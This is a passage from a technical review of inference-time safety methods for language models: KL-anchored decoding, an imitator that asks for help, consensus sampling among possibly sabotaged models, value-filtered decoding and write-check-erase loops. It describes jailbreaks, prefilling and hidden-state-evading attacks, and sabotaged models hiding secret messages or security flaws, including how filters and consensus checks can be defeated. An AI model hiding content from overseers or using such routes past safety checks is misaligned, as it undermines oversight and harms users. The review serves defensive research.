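The experiment does not test one step of the argument. In the theorem, the bad behaviour has a short description because it maximises the reward, whereas silence has a short description whatever the reward. The result was also bad rather than catastrophic. In ordinary practice, KL limits do help with flawed rewards. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a model trained on a standard learned reward performed much better with a KL penalty than without one. With a reward model fine-tuned to err on the low side, the model trained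 without the penalty did better, despite ending up far from the reference model. At least in that test, making the reward more cautious could replace the KL limit.

### What carries over to decoding

The points above concern training that maximises reward. In Anchored Decoding the main model is fixed and doesn't adapt to the budget, so nothing pushes it towards the misbehaviour that uses the least budget. But the budget still multiplies whatever probability the reference model wrongly gives to bad replies, and a few early tokens that use a lot of the budget can still set a pattern that needs little more to continue.

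The search for weak points can also return if the main model learned from a flawed reward, the decoding rule chooses tokens by an imperfect score, or an attacker tries thousands of prompts. A careful imitator can also rule out the fewest possibilities when a prompt is unlike anything in the training data.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the reference with the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This imitator ranks its candidate descriptions of the people it imitates by weight. It keeps a candidate only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives it. The leftover probability is the chance that it asks a person for help.

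Suppose three candidates remain. They assign "Sorry" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and assign the rest to "Sure". The lowest values are 0.8 for "Sorry" and 0.05 for "Sure", which add up to 0.85, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 15% of the time.

If the true description is among the remaining candidates, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the trusted people would. A KL limit relative to this imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people, and actions they would never take keep a probability of zero. The true description stays among the candidates throughout with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times its initial weight.

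The rule resembles Vyas and colleagues' smaller-of-two rule, but it doesn't rescale the resulting probabilities to sum to one. In the counterexample to near access-freeness, rescaling allowed a model to recite a children's book with certainty. This imitator would almost always ask for help in that case.

Requests for help become rarer over time. The 2022 paper proves that if the probability of asking for help at each step is cubed, the sum of these cubes over infinite time is finite. But the decline may be slow, since a request rate of about 1% after a million steps is compatible with that result.

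Nobody has tested the proposal, because the imitator, like the ideal one, cannot be run and has no good approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that using a set of models could be a step in the right direction. Where a catastrophe is possible, they would want a strong argument that the set covers every plausible description.

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argued that rewards may extend to new situations better than imitation does, because people can reward a cure for malaria even if it involves steps they would never have taken themselves. Cohen and colleagues concede part of this, as they expect their method to allow performance somewhat beyond human level but not the best possible.

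### When the prompt corrupts both models

A reference model that behaves well on ordinary prompts may still fail on an attacker's prompts. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue on statistical grounds that jailbreaks are unavoidable for models aligned in the usual way.

They split each prompt into a concept, such as breaking into a house, and a query, which is the wording around it. The query could be a plain question or a story set in a world without ethics. They count a model as jailbroken if the total probability of harmful replies to a prompt is at least p. The threshold p should be very small, since an attacker needs only about 1/p tries to get a harmful reply.

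Their proof makes three assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which replies are possible, and the query changes only their probabilities.
- Alignment training makes harmful replies less likely but does not eliminate them, and few of the possible replies are irrelevant to the concept.
- By changing the query, the attacker can move the model's output distribution a distance of up to ε towards the harmful region.

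The probability that the attacker can find a jailbreak is then at least

1 − γ · (1 − Φ(a + ε · √(n − 1)))

where n is the number of possible replies and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The value of a rises with the number of harmful replies among the n. The factor γ describes how densely training packs models into the part of the safe region that the attacker can't reach, relative to an even spread over all possible output distributions. The probability refers to the random outcome of training, not to repeated tries against one model.

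Because of the square root, a small change can have a large effect. With 10,001 possible replies, an ε of 0.05 adds 5 to the value inside Φ. Su and colleagues also argue that a harmful request has far more possible harmful answers than developers could match with handwritten safe ones.

Suppose the value inside Φ is 3, so 1 − Φ is 0.00135. If training spread models evenly (γ = 1), the lower bound on the attacker's success rate would be 99.9%. At γ = 100 the bound falls to 86.5%, and at γ = 1,000 it is negative, so the attacker's success is no longer guaranteed. Given its three assumptions, the theorem shows how concentrated models must be in the safe region before that guarantee disappears. Alignment training is meant to concentrate models there, so the theorem doesn't prove that every aligned model has a jailbreak. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derive a related limit in *Fundamental Limitations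 of Alignment in Large Language Models* and link it to jailbreaks that make a model act as a malicious persona.

Su and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the KL penalty in preference training, which keeps the trained model close to a reference model that sees the same harmful prompt and can still answer it. A decoding rule that shows both models the same prompt has the same weakness.

Their solution is to add an instruction to the start of the reference model's prompt during training whenever the original prompt is harmful. The instruction is to reply in line with community guidelines and ethical standards. The model being trained still sees the original prompt. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to identify the harmful prompts.

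They tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, against ten kinds of jailbreak and plain harmful requests. On HarmBench, the average attack success rate fell from 42.0% with ordinary DPO to 37.0% with the changed prompt. On 100 AdvBench requests, it fell from 28.4% to 20.9%. The MT-Bench score for following instructions fell from 6.8 to 6.6. Adding the sentence to harmless prompts as well made the model less safe.

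The gains are consistent but modest. A decoding rule could also change harmful prompts before the reference model sees them, and Emde and colleagues go further by hiding the prompt from the reference model entirely. But a rule that changes only harmful prompts must first recognise them, and a jailbreak may be designed to look harmless. In training, the developer can label prompts in advance, without an attacker trying to fool the labeller.

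### Consensus among several models

Sabotage is a different kind of problem because the harm may be invisible in the output. A model could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture, or a security flaw in a long program. Kalai and colleagues cite results from cryptography showing that such hidden content can be impossible to detect by inspection, even for a superintelligent overseer. Consensus sampling, their method for combining several models, instead compares the probabilities that the models give to an output, because a sabotaged model gives its own doctored output a much higher probability than unsabotaged models do.

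This means giving up some good answers, because a brilliant reply that only one model would write can't be distinguished from sabotage. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss and point to the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. The US standards agency NIST adopted it when it seemed the most elegant design, and years later it emerged that the National Security Agency had built in a backdoor.

In each of up to R rounds, the procedure draws a reply from one of k models, s of which are assumed to be safe. The probability of accepting the reply is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give the reply, divided by the average of all k probabilities.

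This table works through three invented replies for three models with s = 2.

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two smallest | Average of all | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture with a hidden message | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.134 | 0.7% |
| Ordinary reply | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.0225 | 0.025 | 90% |
| Harmful reply to a shared jailbreak | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 90% |

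The chance of drawing a reply in a given round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance cancels that average, so the chance of returning the reply in that round is the average of the s smallest probabilities. For the picture with the hidden message, this is 0.001, compared with 0.134 if the system returned a reply from a random model. Model 1 could raise its own probability from 0.4 to 1 without changing the 0.001 figure.

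The average of the s smallest values can't exceed the average of the s safe models' values, so the total risk over R rounds is at most R times the safe models' average risk. If the safe models would insert a particular security flaw one time in a trillion, the limit over ten rounds is one in 100 billion.

How often the procedure declines to answer depends on how much the models agree. Let Z be the sum, over all possible replies, of the average of the s smallest probabilities. This is the chance that a round returns something, so the procedure gives no answer with probability

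(1 − Z)^R

The overlap of two safe models is the sum, over all replies, of the smaller of their two probabilities, which equals one minus their total variation distance. If a third model is sabotaged, Z is at least half the overlap. With an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, and the procedure declines at most 35% of the time with ten rounds and at most 0.5% with fifty. This limit on declining requires a majority of safe models. The risk bound holds even without one, but sabotaged models can then force the system to decline every time.

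More rounds reduce refusals but raise the risk bound. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can improve on this trade-off in the worst case.

They also limit how much a saboteur can communicate. The output is distributed as if the safe models had written R replies in advance and the saboteur could influence only which one the system returns, or whether it returns none. That is a choice among R + 1 options, so one reply leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is 2.3 bits when R = 4. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so 29 replies could leak 67 bits.

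### Two small tests

Kalai and colleagues first tried the method on strings of 64 random bits. One safe source produced ones and zeros with equal probability, and the other produced ones 52% of the time. The sabotaged source hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits at positions fixed by a key. Over 20,000 trials per setting, the method suppressed long secrets much more strongly than short ones. It can do little about a one-bit secret, because a safe source produces the same bit by chance about half the time. The test also favoured the method, because the two safe sources have a calculated overlap of about 87%.

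The image test, in which the procedure never returned a doctored picture in 30 trials, was easier still. The hidden card numbers were 67 bits long, and the sabotaged source gave probability 1 to its own picture and 0 to everything else, which makes it very easy to spot. The two honest sources were the same model, Janus-Pro-7B, sampled twice, so they overlapped completely. Z is then one half, and the formula predicts that the system will decline 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% of the time for one to four rounds. The measured rates were 37%, 23%, 10% and 0%, close to what 30 trials should give. With so few trials, the true leak rate could be as high as 12%. The test also does not show how the procedure would perform with models that differ from each other.

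### Backdoors and shared jailbreaks

To get a backdoor past consensus sampling, an attacker must plant the same one in more than k − s models, which is two of the three in the table. A shared jailbreak doesn't require planting anything. In the table's third row, a jailbreak has affected all three models about equally, so the harmful reply passes as easily as the ordinary one.

The size of the starting risk also matters. Presenting his and his colleagues' work in November 2025, Adam Kalai guessed that today's models might have a 5% chance of being jailbroken. Multiplying this by ten gives a bound of 50%, which is of little use. An honest model should be so unlikely to hide a secret message or plant a security flaw that multiplying that risk by ten hardly matters.

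Related evidence from ordinary question answering suggests that different models make the same mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four models from different families. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on the mathematics set MATH-500, but only 76.9% of the time on the difficult science questions of GPQA. These errors did not come from jailbreaks, but they show that agreement between models can be weak evidence of correctness in hard cases.

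### Why long replies overlap so little

Suppose two honest models repeatedly choose between two equally good wordings. One picks the first wording 60% of the time, and the other picks the second 60% of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 for a single choice. If the choices are independent, it falls to 0.37 after 20 choices, 0.04 after 100, and roughly 1 in 20,000 after 400. A system that combined these two with one sabotaged model would almost never return a long reply.

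Raising R until they do doesn't really solve the problem. The procedure needs 1/Z rounds on average to return something, and with no limit on rounds, its risk bound is 1/Z times the safe models' average risk. After 400 such choices, 1/Z is about 40,000. A copyright method by Vyas and colleagues that redraws rejected replies has the same problem, since the number of draws it needs is proportional to one over the acceptance rate.

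In practice, a model's choices depend on each other. Kalai and colleagues note, for example, that a good model tends to stick to the punctuation style it started with. This dependence slows the decline in overlap, but they cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues that found little overlap even between models trained in the same way.

Overlap is much higher when the form of the answer leaves little freedom, as with yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas or people's names. For longer text, Kalai and colleagues suggest designing the models to agree. A small model, too weak to hide anything clever, could write the final text from hints supplied by several large ones, or developers could train the large models to stay close to the small one. The procedure could also multiply every acceptance probability by 2^L, capped at 1. This would lead to far fewer refusals but raise the risk bound by the same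 factor and allow L more bits to leak per reply. They have tested none of these ideas.

### A version that always answers

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, consider frequent refusals too great a drawback. Their version, Reliable Consensus Sampling, runs the same R rounds but keeps every rejected reply. If all rounds fail, it selects the rejected replies with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them. For each one, it adds up all but the s smallest probabilities, then returns the reply with the highest total.

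This adds a term to the risk bound, which becomes

R · (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ

where ρ is the probability that this last step returns something harmful. Cui and colleagues argue that the new term becomes negligible as R grows. But it is small only if the original procedure would rarely have declined. If the models hardly overlap and R is 10, (1 − Z)^R is close to 1, and nothing in the proof limits ρ.

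The last step can even favour the saboteur. Suppose R = 2 and the program has rejected the first two replies in the table above. With three models and s = 2, each reply's total is its largest single probability, which is 0.4 for the picture with the hidden message and 0.03 for the ordinary reply, so the program returns the picture. Cui and colleagues designed the step to counter a different strategy, in which saboteurs give safe replies almost no probability so that the system rejects them. In that case, the largest probabilities come from honest models, and the step works as intended.

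They also add a feedback rule. If someone later finds that a reply was unsafe, then for similar prompts the system stops using the model that gave that reply the highest probability. In their simulations, about 90% of the models that this rule singled out were unsafe.

They report an average "safe rate" of 77.4%, compared with 12.6% for the original method. The safe rate measures how often the system returned a reply written by an honest model, so refusals count as failures. The next table shows the original method's figures recalculated as a share of the replies it actually gave.

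| Situation | Original method answered | Its answers written by honest models | New method's answers written by honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half the models sabotaged | 28% | 72% | 83% |
| Half sabotaged | 27% | 58% | 81% |
| Saboteurs cooperate | 17% | 9% | 68% |

The new method still does better, and by a large margin when the saboteurs cooperate. But Cui and colleagues only simulated sabotaged models, by altering the output probabilities of Qwen models, and they did not check whether any reply was harmful. A sabotaged model can still produce a harmless reply, and the original guarantee limits only the probability of harmful replies, whichever model produces them.

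## Allowing only words from which the reply is likely to end safely

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that removes every next token from which the reply seems too unlikely to end safely. The filter uses a score trained to estimate that likelihood, whereas distance limits and mixing rules take their standard of safety from a second model. The main model chooses among the remaining tokens as it normally would, so its output changes only where something looks dangerous. The filter acts before a token is added to the text, unlike guard models that make a system rewrite a bad passage. The method also limits how often the filter interferes with replies that would have been safe anyway.

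### The value of an unfinished reply

The score is an estimate of the value function. For a prompt x and the first t tokens of a reply, the value is

V(x, y₁ … y_t) = the probability that the finished reply is safe if the main model writes the rest

A finished reply has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if not. At any earlier point, the value is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the main model's next-token probabilities. For the jailbroken model in the two-token example, "Sure" has a value of 0.05 and "Sorry" 0.99, so the value before the first token is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.99, or about 0.24.

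An exact calculation would have to cover every possible continuation, so developers train a network to estimate the value. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to train it. In one, the main model writes many complete replies, a judge labels each one, and the network learns to predict the label from every partial version of the reply. A single label is noisy, because a good beginning can end badly by chance, but the labels are right on average. The other way uses the averaging property. The network's target for an unfinished text is the average of its own estimates one token later, and only finished replies need a label. This method also works with replies the main model did not write.

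Einbinder and colleagues trained a network to predict whether the finished reply will be labelled safe or unsafe. For each of three datasets, they took 5,000 prompts, had the main model write 16 or 24 replies to each, and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to label the replies. The network has only three layers because its input is the main model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which that model computes its next-token distribution.

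The resulting score rates a safe reply above an unsafe one about 94% to 96% of the time. It is less reliable as a probability, with an average error of 13 to 20 percentage points. It can also miss many unsafe replies when only the start is available. On the BeaverTails dataset, with a cut-off of 0.5, it missed 47% of them when computed from the first quarter of the text.

The value is an average over the ways a reply might continue. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) proposes a stricter version that estimates the worst case instead.

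### Three rules on four tokens

Suppose a jailbroken model has four options for the first word of its reply to the burglary request. One of them, "Breaking", usually leads to a safe reply, such as "Breaking into a house is a crime". The probabilities and values in this example are invented.

| Token | Main model | Value | Gibbs policy, λ = 5 | ARGS, w = 1.5 | Filter, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
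| "Sure" | 60% | 0.05 | 3.2% | 0% | 0% |
| "First" | 20% | 0.10 | 1.4% | 0% | 0% |
| "Breaking" | 5% | 0.70 | 6.9% | 0% | 25% |
| "Sorry" | 15% | 0.99 | 88.5% | 100% | 75% |

The Gibbs policy multiplies each token's probability by e^(λV) and rescales, as in the formula for preference training.

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) adds instead of multiplying. It gives each of the most likely tokens the score p(v) + w · V(v) and always picks the token with the highest score. Here that is "Sorry", with 0.15 + 1.5 × 0.99, or about 1.64. If w were below about 0.48, it would pick "Sure" every time. A second version of ARGS samples from the scores, and it is the same as the Gibbs policy if it adds the value to the logarithm of the probability.

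Khanov and colleagues took their rating from a reward model, trained to predict which of two complete replies people prefer, rather than from a value function. On a version of LLaMA-7B, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, but the reward was measured with the same model that steered the text. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated ARGS as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. When w was too large, the text became less coherent, and eventually the reward fell too.

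Value-filtered decoding removes every token whose value is below the threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so "Breaking" and "Sorry" keep their original ratio of one to three.

This difference matters most for harmless requests. Suppose someone locked out of their own house asks for help, and "Sure" has a probability of 90% and a value of 0.97, while "Sorry" has a probability of 10% and a value of 1. The filter leaves these probabilities unchanged, but the Gibbs policy with λ = 5 raises the chance of a refusal from 10% to 11.4%. Small shifts like this occur at every token, so few replies come out unchanged.

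Earlier methods also removed or reordered candidates, without a limit on false alarms. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes ShieldHead, which prunes tokens that a small safety network rates as risky. In *Root Defence Strategies*, Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2024) used a hidden-state classifier to reorder the most likely tokens, with the safest first. This lowered Vicuna-7B's compliance with plain harmful requests from 42.3% to 5.3%. One reply changed direction mid-sentence and became ungrammatical: "The best way of stealing a car is not advisable". Zeng and colleagues note that their method may fail if none of the most likely tokens is safe.

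### Two ways of staying close to the main model

The Gibbs policy and the filter each keep the output q as close as possible to the main model's distribution p, but under different conditions. The Gibbs policy solves a problem with a KL penalty:

maximise λ · (average value under q) − KL(q ‖ p)

Let g be the Gibbs policy and Z its normalizing constant. With natural logarithms, the expression above equals log Z − KL(q ‖ g) for every q. Since log Z does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero when q equals g and positive otherwise, the Gibbs policy is the only best choice.

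The filter solves a problem in which KL divergence is the only thing to minimise:

minimise KL(q ‖ p), subject to q(v) = 0 for every token v with V(v) < c

Let p be the main model's distribution, f the filtered distribution, and A the total probability that p gives to allowed tokens. For every distribution q that uses only allowed tokens, KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ f) + log(1/A). The first term is zero when q = f, so f is the closest such distribution to p, with a divergence of log(1/A). In the table, A is 0.2, so the divergence is 2.32 bits.

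The Gibbs policy has a divergence of only 2.11 bits there, and its average value is slightly higher, at 0.93 compared with 0.92. It does better because no other rule reaches a given average value with less divergence. But it still assigns "Sure" and "First" a combined probability of 4.6%, whereas the filter diverges more because it excludes them altogether.

A Gibbs policy can also reweight tokens only when needed. Einbinder and colleagues derive a version that sets λ separately at each token. If the average value is already at least c, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is just large enough to raise the average to c. Their experiments, however, used a fixed λ, as existing methods do. Mudgal and colleagues found that reweighting single tokens did little to make dialogue more helpful and harmless. Drawing several blocks of up to 32 tokens and keeping the one with the highest value worked much better.

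### The floor under safety

Removing tokens whose values are below c raises the average value of the remaining tokens. Einbinder and colleagues apply this step by step, working backwards from the end of the reply. They prove that from any text the filter can reach, the reply is at least as likely to end safely as under the main model, with a probability of at least c.

With an exact value function, the filter would do better than this floor. A finished reply has a value of 0 if it is unsafe and 1 if it is safe, so any positive threshold c excludes the last token of an unsafe reply. The filter also can't run out of allowed tokens partway through a reply. If the current value is at least c, the values one token later average at least c, so at least one next token is allowed. An exact filter would therefore produce only safe replies, as long as at least one opening token is allowed.

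The working version differs in that its score is an estimate and it does not check the whole vocabulary. The program draws a token from the main model and keeps it if its score is high enough. Otherwise, it draws up to 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If none passes, it uses the drawn token with the highest score.

InferenceGuard, the method in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), tracks a safety budget as the reply grows and gives an infinite penalty to any reply that exhausts it. In theory, an exact solution is safe with a probability approaching one. The practical version, which relies on search and, in one variant, a learned estimate, can fall short of this. It made 91.04% of replies safe on Alpaca-7B and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3. Ji and colleagues call robustness to attack crucial but leave it outside the scope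 of their work.

### How often the filter disturbs a safe reply

The filter disturbs a reply that the main model would have ended safely if the reply's value drops below c along the way. A counting argument shows why this must be rare when most replies are safe.

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 replies end safely and the threshold is 0.1. More than 90% of the replies whose value drops below 0.1 at some point can be expected to end unsafely. Only 50 replies end unsafely, so at most about 55 can have dropped below the threshold, and at most five or six of those are safe. That is about 0.6% of the 950 safe replies.

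The general bound is

disturbed share of safe replies ≤ c/(1 − c) · average of (1 − p)/p

where p is now the share of the main model's replies to a prompt that are safe, and the average runs over the prompts that produced safe replies. At a threshold of 0.1, the first factor is 1/9.

| Share of replies to every prompt that are safe | (1 − p)/p | Most safe replies the filter can disturb |
|---|---|---|
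| 95% | 0.053 | 0.6% |
| 85% | 0.18 | 2% |
| 50% | 1 | 11% |
| 20% | 4 | 44% |
| 10% | 9 | no limit |

Einbinder and colleagues prove the bound by tracking the odds of harm through the reply. Let S be the current odds, (1 − V)/V, divided by the odds at the start, (1 − p)/p, so that S begins at 1. By Bayes' rule, S is also a likelihood ratio, the probability of the text so far among unsafe replies divided by its probability among safe ones. When the next token is drawn from the safe replies, the expected value of S after that token equals its current value. This makes S a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

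By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1, makes only fair bets and cannot go into debt has at most a 1/M chance of ever reaching M. The same bound applies to S, the odds of harm divided by their starting value. A value below 0.1 means the odds of harm are above 9. If 95% of replies are safe, the odds start at 1/19, so S has to reach 171, and the chance of that is at most 1/171, or about 0.6%. If only 20% are safe, the odds start at 4, so S has to reach only 2.25, and the chance is at most 44%.

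### Setting the threshold from data

The bound holds for the exact value function, which is not known in practice. To restore a guarantee for a learned score, Einbinder and colleagues use conformal risk control, a general method for choosing a cut-off from held-out examples.

They set aside 1,000 of the main model's replies to prompts from the same dataset and kept the safe ones, about 860 for HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They recorded the lowest score at any point in each safe reply. For a target of 5%, they chose the highest threshold that would disturb no more than 42 of the 860. If a new safe reply is drawn in the same way and its lowest score is ranked with the other 860, it is equally likely to hold any of the 861 ranks, so the filter disturbs it with a probability of at most 5%.

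The limit holds for any score, even random numbers, though random numbers would make the replies no safer. A bad score leads to a low threshold, so the filter removes little. The calibration uses only safe replies, so it gives no guarantee about how many unsafe ones get through. The 5% is also an average over all safe replies, so the filter could disturb safe replies to one kind of question, such as those about medication, much more often.

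### When the score is wrong

An error in a score changes the filter's output only if it moves a token across the threshold. In the table of four tokens, the scores closest to the threshold of 0.5 are 0.70 above it and 0.10 below it. If every score is off by up to 0.15, the same two tokens remain allowed and "Sorry" stays at 75%.

Under the Gibbs policy, errors of this size can lower the probability of "Sorry" from 88% to 63%. In general, score errors of up to η can shift the Gibbs policy by a total variation distance of up to tanh(λη/2), which is 0.36 here.

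The filter is the more fragile of the two near the threshold. If "Sure" had a value of 0.4 instead of 0.05, an error of 0.15 could lift that value over the threshold, and the word's probability would jump from zero to 75%.

Einbinder and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the scores, with a spread of up to twice the score's variation within a reply. The filter produced more harmless replies than Controlled Decoding, Mudgal and colleagues' version of the Gibbs policy, in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, the results do not show that the Gibbs policy is more sensitive to noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, another of the three datasets, the filter's share of harmless replies fell from 93.5% to 87.5% at the highest noise level, while Controlled Decoding's stayed at 79.5%. The comparison used λ = 0.2, a setting so weak that even exact values can change the ratio between two tokens' probabilities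 by at most 22%, so the scores had little effect on Controlled Decoding for noise to disrupt.

### What the filter achieved on ordinary prompts

The main experiments used three open models (Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B) with prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with ordinary decoding, ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS, which approximates the Gibbs policy by rejecting tokens that fall short of a rising target. The filter, ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS all used the same learned score.

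Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged whether each reply was harmless and whether it was helpful. A reply counted as helpful if it did what the user asked, even if that was a crime, so a filter that prevents harm will somewhat lower the share of helpful replies. Without the filter, 84% of replies were harmless on HH-RLHF and 86% on BeaverTails.

| Target for disturbed safe replies | HH-RLHF: harmless | Helpful | Unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless | Helpful | Unchanged |
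|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 55.5% | 69.2% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 51.0% | 31.0% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |

The measured share of safe replies that the filter changed closely followed the target. The filter's replies also stayed much closer in meaning to the main model's than those of the other methods, which changed every reply. For a given level of harmlessness, the filter's replies were about as helpful as the other methods' or somewhat more helpful on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but no more helpful on PKU-SafeRLHF.

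However, with a strict disturbance target of 5%, harmlessness was within the margin of error of ordinary decoding. Reaching 93.5% harmlessness on HH-RLHF took a target of 45%, and the filter then changed more than half of all replies. With an exact value function, a threshold of 0.1 would disturb at most about 2% of safe replies on this dataset and let no unsafe ones through. Most of the gap between the actual filter and this ideal one must come from errors in the score.

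The filter can make a reply safer, but it can also turn a safe reply unsafe. Asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, Mistral without the filter began with advice on planning a heist. With the filter, the reply turned to appraising and collecting jewellery. Asked about Molotov cocktails, Mistral without the filter declined and suggested safer hobbies, but with the filter it started to describe what one consists of.

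The judge model is another reason to doubt the results. It used the same instructions to label the score's training data and to grade the results, so a mistake it makes consistently would go unnoticed. Einbinder and colleagues agreed with it on 256 of 280 examples (91.4%), and the 8.6% disagreement is nearly as large as the improvements in the table.

The fallback was needed in fewer than 10% of replies at most settings, but in 68% at the 85% target on HH-RLHF. Speed on that dataset fell from 69 tokens per second at the 5% target to 45 at the 85% target.

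### Under attack

Einbinder and colleagues did not test the filter against jailbreaks, prefilling or adaptive attacks. Many of their prompts are harmful requests, but taken unchanged from the datasets, and they interfered with the score only by adding random noise.

The limit on disturbed replies would not stop an attacker even if it held, because it restricts false alarms, not the misses an attacker is looking for. It also assumes that new prompts resemble those in the calibration set, and an attacker can choose prompts that don't.

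The minimum safety threshold does address missed harmful replies, and with an exact value function it would stop many jailbreaks. The value depends on the attacker's prompt, so a prompt that makes harm nearly certain after "Sure" also lowers the value of "Sure". But a learned score is trained on ordinary prompts and computed from the hidden state of the model that the jailbreak has manipulated. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites attacks that defeated hidden-state defences by optimising for both a harmful reply and harmless-looking hidden states. To get past the filter, such an attack only has to raise one dangerous token's score above the threshold at each step.

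A jailbreak can also make safe tokens so unlikely that sampling often misses them. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of 20%, as in the table, 40 draws almost always include one. If a stronger jailbreak reduces the total to 1%, all 40 draws miss 67% of the time, and the program falls back on the least bad of the dangerous tokens.

Related methods have done poorly against prefilling. Qiu, Li and colleagues (*Saffron-1*, 2025) gave Llama 3 8B the first ten tokens of harmful answers and had it continue for up to 32 more, using a small safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, to score the continuations. Beam search, which extends several partial replies at once and keeps the best, let 78% of the attacks succeed. Considering twice as many continuations reduced this to 56% but took 2.6 times the computation. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing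 one, let 88% to 91% succeed. Drawing several complete continuations and keeping the one scored safest took about as much computation as the tree search and let around 50% succeed.

These tests used only about 33 requests and no hard threshold, so they are indirect evidence about the filter. Qiu and colleagues' remedy is a score that rates every possible next token in a single pass, which makes a wider search practical. A filter with this score would not have to find a safe token by chance. But their search still considers only tokens to which the main model assigns high probability, so it would still miss a refusal that a jailbreak has made very improbable.

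## Checking the reply as it forms and going back

A value threshold requires the program to judge each token before the rest of the reply exists. Other methods let the model write a short passage first, then judge it and erase it if it is harmful. A passage is easier to judge than an ambiguous opening such as "Sure". *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out that the system can either hold text back until the check finishes, which makes the user wait, or display the text at once and risk showing something harmful.

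### Write, check, erase

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) hides only the latest 40 tokens of the reply in a buffer, and shows older tokens to the user as new ones push them out. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model (a classifier trained to recognise harmful replies) reads the request and the whole reply so far. If it labels the text unsafe, the program empties the buffer, returns the model to its state 40 tokens earlier, and generates the passage again under a stronger constraint. It makes up to five attempts. If they all fail, generation continues anyway, so the loop doesn't guarantee a safe reply.

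The case for constraining the model only after an alarm comes from a pilot study in which the constraint was always on. Hu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer requests from BeaverTails using contrastive decoding. At every token, they subtracted from its logits α times the logits of an uncensored version of the same model, which they had also instructed to ignore moral and legal limits. A classifier from the HarmBench project judged harm. To measure quality, GPT-4o compared each reply with its own answer to the same request, and the score is roughly the share of comparisons the replies won.

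Raising α from 0 to 1 cut the share of harmful replies from 12.28% to 6.55%. But quality fell from 64.5 to nearly zero on requests that the model had answered safely without correction.

The formula probably explains much of this collapse. In the contrastive rule that Bach and colleagues tested, a token keeps its logit if the two models agree on it. Here, at α = 1, the logits cancel out when the models agree, so every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely. The pilot is therefore strong evidence against this formula but weaker evidence against always-on constraints in general.

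The next table shows the results when Hu and colleagues applied a constraint only after an alarm, and only to the 40 replacement tokens. The wait includes the first 40 hidden tokens and another 40 for each new attempt.

| Method | Harmful replies | Quality | Average wait, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token (α = 1) | 6.55% | 0.01 | not reported |
| Loop with plain resampling | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.2 |
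| Loop with ARGS | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.1 |
| Loop with contrastive decoding (α = 1) | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.7 |
| Loop with a fixed apology | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.2 |
| Loop with self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.1 |

Self-criticism changes the text that the model continues from, not the probabilities. The program shows the model the request and its draft, and prompts it for a brief self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The program then puts this criticism into the empty buffer, the model continues from there, and the user sees the correction. In one published example, a reply about making a walkway slippery suggests water, breaks off to apologise, and turns to ways of making walkways safer.

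Much of the drop in harmful replies comes from the opening phrase. Inserting it without asking for any criticism lowered the rate to 6.09%, much as a prefilled refusal made Qi and colleagues' base model look safe. Self-criticism was about as safe as contrastive decoding inside the loop (4.53% and 4.57%), but it reduced quality less.

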